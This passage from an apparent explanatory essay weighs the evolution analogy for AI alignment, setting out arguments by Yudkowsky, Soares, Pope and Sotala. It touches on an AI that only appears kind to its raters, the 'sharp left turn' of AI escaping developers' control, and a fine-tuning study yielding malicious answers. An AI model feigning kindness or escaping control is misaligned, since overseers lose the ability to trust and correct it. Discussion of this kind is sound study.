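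One objection is that many people want children and love the ones they have. *A lot of people want kids*, a page in the online companion to the book, replies that people compete for promotions and university places far more than for chances to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors. It then describes a hypothetical treatment that replaces the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, leaving her personality the same and making her immune to every illness. Yudkowsky and Soares think most parents would eventually be delighted to accept it, although their genes would no longer be passed on. On this account, parents love the child and not the genes, and caring for a child has helped pass on their genes only because no such treatment existed.

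Soares considers it fairly uncontroversial that people don't maximise their fitness. He considers it more controversial to make the stronger claim that the future would not be particularly good if an AI cared about goodness only in the way people care about fitness. He thinks the gap between what the AI pursued and what people value would grow as the AI became more capable, just as contraception widened the gap between sex and reproduction.

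The biologist who understands fitness and ignores it also knows without caring, but the example is odd because nobody ever held fitness as a value, whereas monks did hold the value that the historian knows. Soares agrees that evolution can't want anything. The example therefore adds little to the claim that people can understand a value without caring about it. It is more useful as evidence that a process can favour an outcome for millions of years and still produce minds that don't care about it.

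Some critics deny that evolution failed. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence greatly increased the number of copies of human genes in the world. It adds that if intelligence regularly turned species away from reproduction, we should find ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs that died out when they stopped having young. This is a fair point about results so far, but it is weaker evidence about motives, since a species can multiply while none of its members cares about fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares expect better technology to widen the gap between what people want and what spreads their genes.

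Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) argues that evolution selected for traits such as hunger and affection for babies, and that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait. People still have those traits, so if the analogy holds, Sotala argues, AIs should be more likely to do what developers selected them to do. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue, one character similarly objects that developers train networks for very specific tasks and the networks learn to do them. These replies make it less surprising that training usually works, but they don't rule out that developers will select an AI that only appears kind.

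### What evolution adjusts and what training adjusts

Pope mainly objects that the argument from evolution compares the wrong things. He divides every learner into three levels, which the following table describes.

| What it does | In a person | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Sets how learning works | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights |
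| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of neurons | Activations |

Evolution adjusts the genome, but people's values depend on the connections that form as they learn, and children don't inherit those. In training, developers adjust the weights, which hold what the network has learned. Pope compares evolution to someone trying to land a plane at a particular airport who doesn't know where the airport is and can change only the shape of the fuselage at take-off.

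Brains update far more often than evolution does. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Evolution then makes one slight change to the mix of genes, and most of what the brain learned is lost when the person dies. No sensible developer would train an AI this way. The essay mainly argues against the prediction that AI will suddenly become far more capable and escape its developers' control, as people stopped pursuing what natural selection had favored, but the comparison applies to values too.

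Pope also rejects the idea that evolution "trained" people on the savanna and then "deployed" them in cities. A modern person learns from rewards throughout her life, so she and her distant ancestor are products of two separate training runs. She likes ice cream because her brain rewards her for eating sugar and fat, and blocking that reward would keep the preference from forming. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose details they don't know.

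Pope also argues that evolution had no way to reward a concern for fitness, because our ancestors had no such concept. A network trained on human writing will have concepts of human values while developers are still shaping its behaviour. One objection is that people have presumably always known what grandchildren are. A strong desire for as many grandchildren as possible would have served fitness much better than a taste for status, yet in most people other desires easily outweigh it. But Byrnes's account of the brain supports Pope's argument. If genes can't specify which neurons will come to represent an abstract idea, evolution couldn't easily have attached a reward to the idea of grandchildren, even if every ancestor had it. Training a network avoids this difficulty because it can change the weights that represent an idea.

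Training may still strengthen the wrong concept. A network that has a concept of kindness also has a concept of what will look kind to the person rating its answer, and rewarding a good answer could strengthen either. Pope's objection removes evolution as evidence that training must fail, but it doesn't show that training will succeed. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, a critical reply, similarly notes that Pope doesn't claim human evolution as support for his own side but denies that it supports anyone's.

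Another line of criticism again likens training to evolution. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, notes that developers train a network on an internet's worth of text. No one reads that much in a lifetime, so pretraining may correspond better to the history of a species than to a childhood. That is a good reason to distrust close comparisons between a network and a growing child, but it doesn't answer Pope, because training still changes the weights directly, and evolution has no comparable access to what a brain has learned.

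Readers of Pope's essay also asked whether newer models revive the analogy, since they may reason for a long time before receiving a single reward, much as an animal lives its life before selection acts. One reader answered that developers can reward or penalise the reasoning itself, which evolution can't do with an animal's thoughts. Unlike a newborn, the model also starts each problem with a representation of human values.

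Pope says that learning within a lifetime tells us more about AI than evolution does, but adds in a footnote that this is a very low bar. If he is right, people's success at acquiring values is also only modest evidence that networks will acquire them.

### Injury and training

Surgery damaged EVR's brain after he had already learned to care. Developers train a network from random weights, and nothing in ordinary training corresponds to a tumour or a stroke. So patients like him can show that a mature system may lose concern and keep its knowledge, but they can't show whether training would produce a system in that condition. Plaut's reading network, which was damaged after it was trained, is more like these patients than any chatbot is.

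Fine-tuning, in which developers briefly train a finished network further, is a better match. It still resembles a drug more than an injury, because it shifts the network's tendencies without necessarily destroying anything. In 2025, Jan Betley and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with undisclosed security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to some unrelated questions. It presumably still knew what people consider wrong, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

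### Where the rewards come from

A person's drives may explain why she is indifferent to some values. Critics can say that this explanation doesn't carry over to a network, because a network has no hypothalamus.

Under Pope's levels, this difference is smaller than it looks. The genome specifies a person's drives, and the training code specifies how a network earns reward, so in both cases the rule for reward isn't learned. During training, a network could learn to represent a value that the reward never favours, just as a person can understand a value that none of her drives supports. The difference is real after training, because a network with fixed weights no longer learns from reward.

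Whether a network trained end to end could still care about a value after training depends on whether caring requires a continuing source of reward. The human evidence can't settle this, because lasting dispositions and a source of reward have always occurred together in people.

### Learning morality from text

The cases of brain injury in infancy suggest that a child needs some capacity for concern to learn morality. A language model gains moral knowledge by predicting text, without having to feel ashamed when it breaks a rule or upset when someone cries. It could therefore be easier for a network than for a person to learn right from wrong without caring about it.

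But if predicting people well means reproducing some of what motivates them, the same training also gives a network a way to come to care. The historian doesn't have this, since nobody trained her to continue a monk's sentences in his voice.

A network that cared about nothing might understand values only shallowly, because it would have no loyalties of its own to compare with a monk's. But it could still recite a value, predict how someone who held it would act, and extend it to new cases, which is enough for the claim that a system can know a value without caring about it.

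### One species

Billions of people have lived, but they all had much the same brain with much the same drives. Yudkowsky compares the range of possible minds to a giant sphere with every human in one tiny part of it. If that is right, humans are close to a single observation, and someone who knew only people could badly misjudge what other minds care about.

Pope thinks the picture is misleading because only a few learning methods work well and most available training data is human writing. He therefore expects the AI systems people build to occupy a small region of possible minds, not far from our own. His argument is more plausible for a network trained mostly to imitate text than for one trained at length on its own successes and failures.
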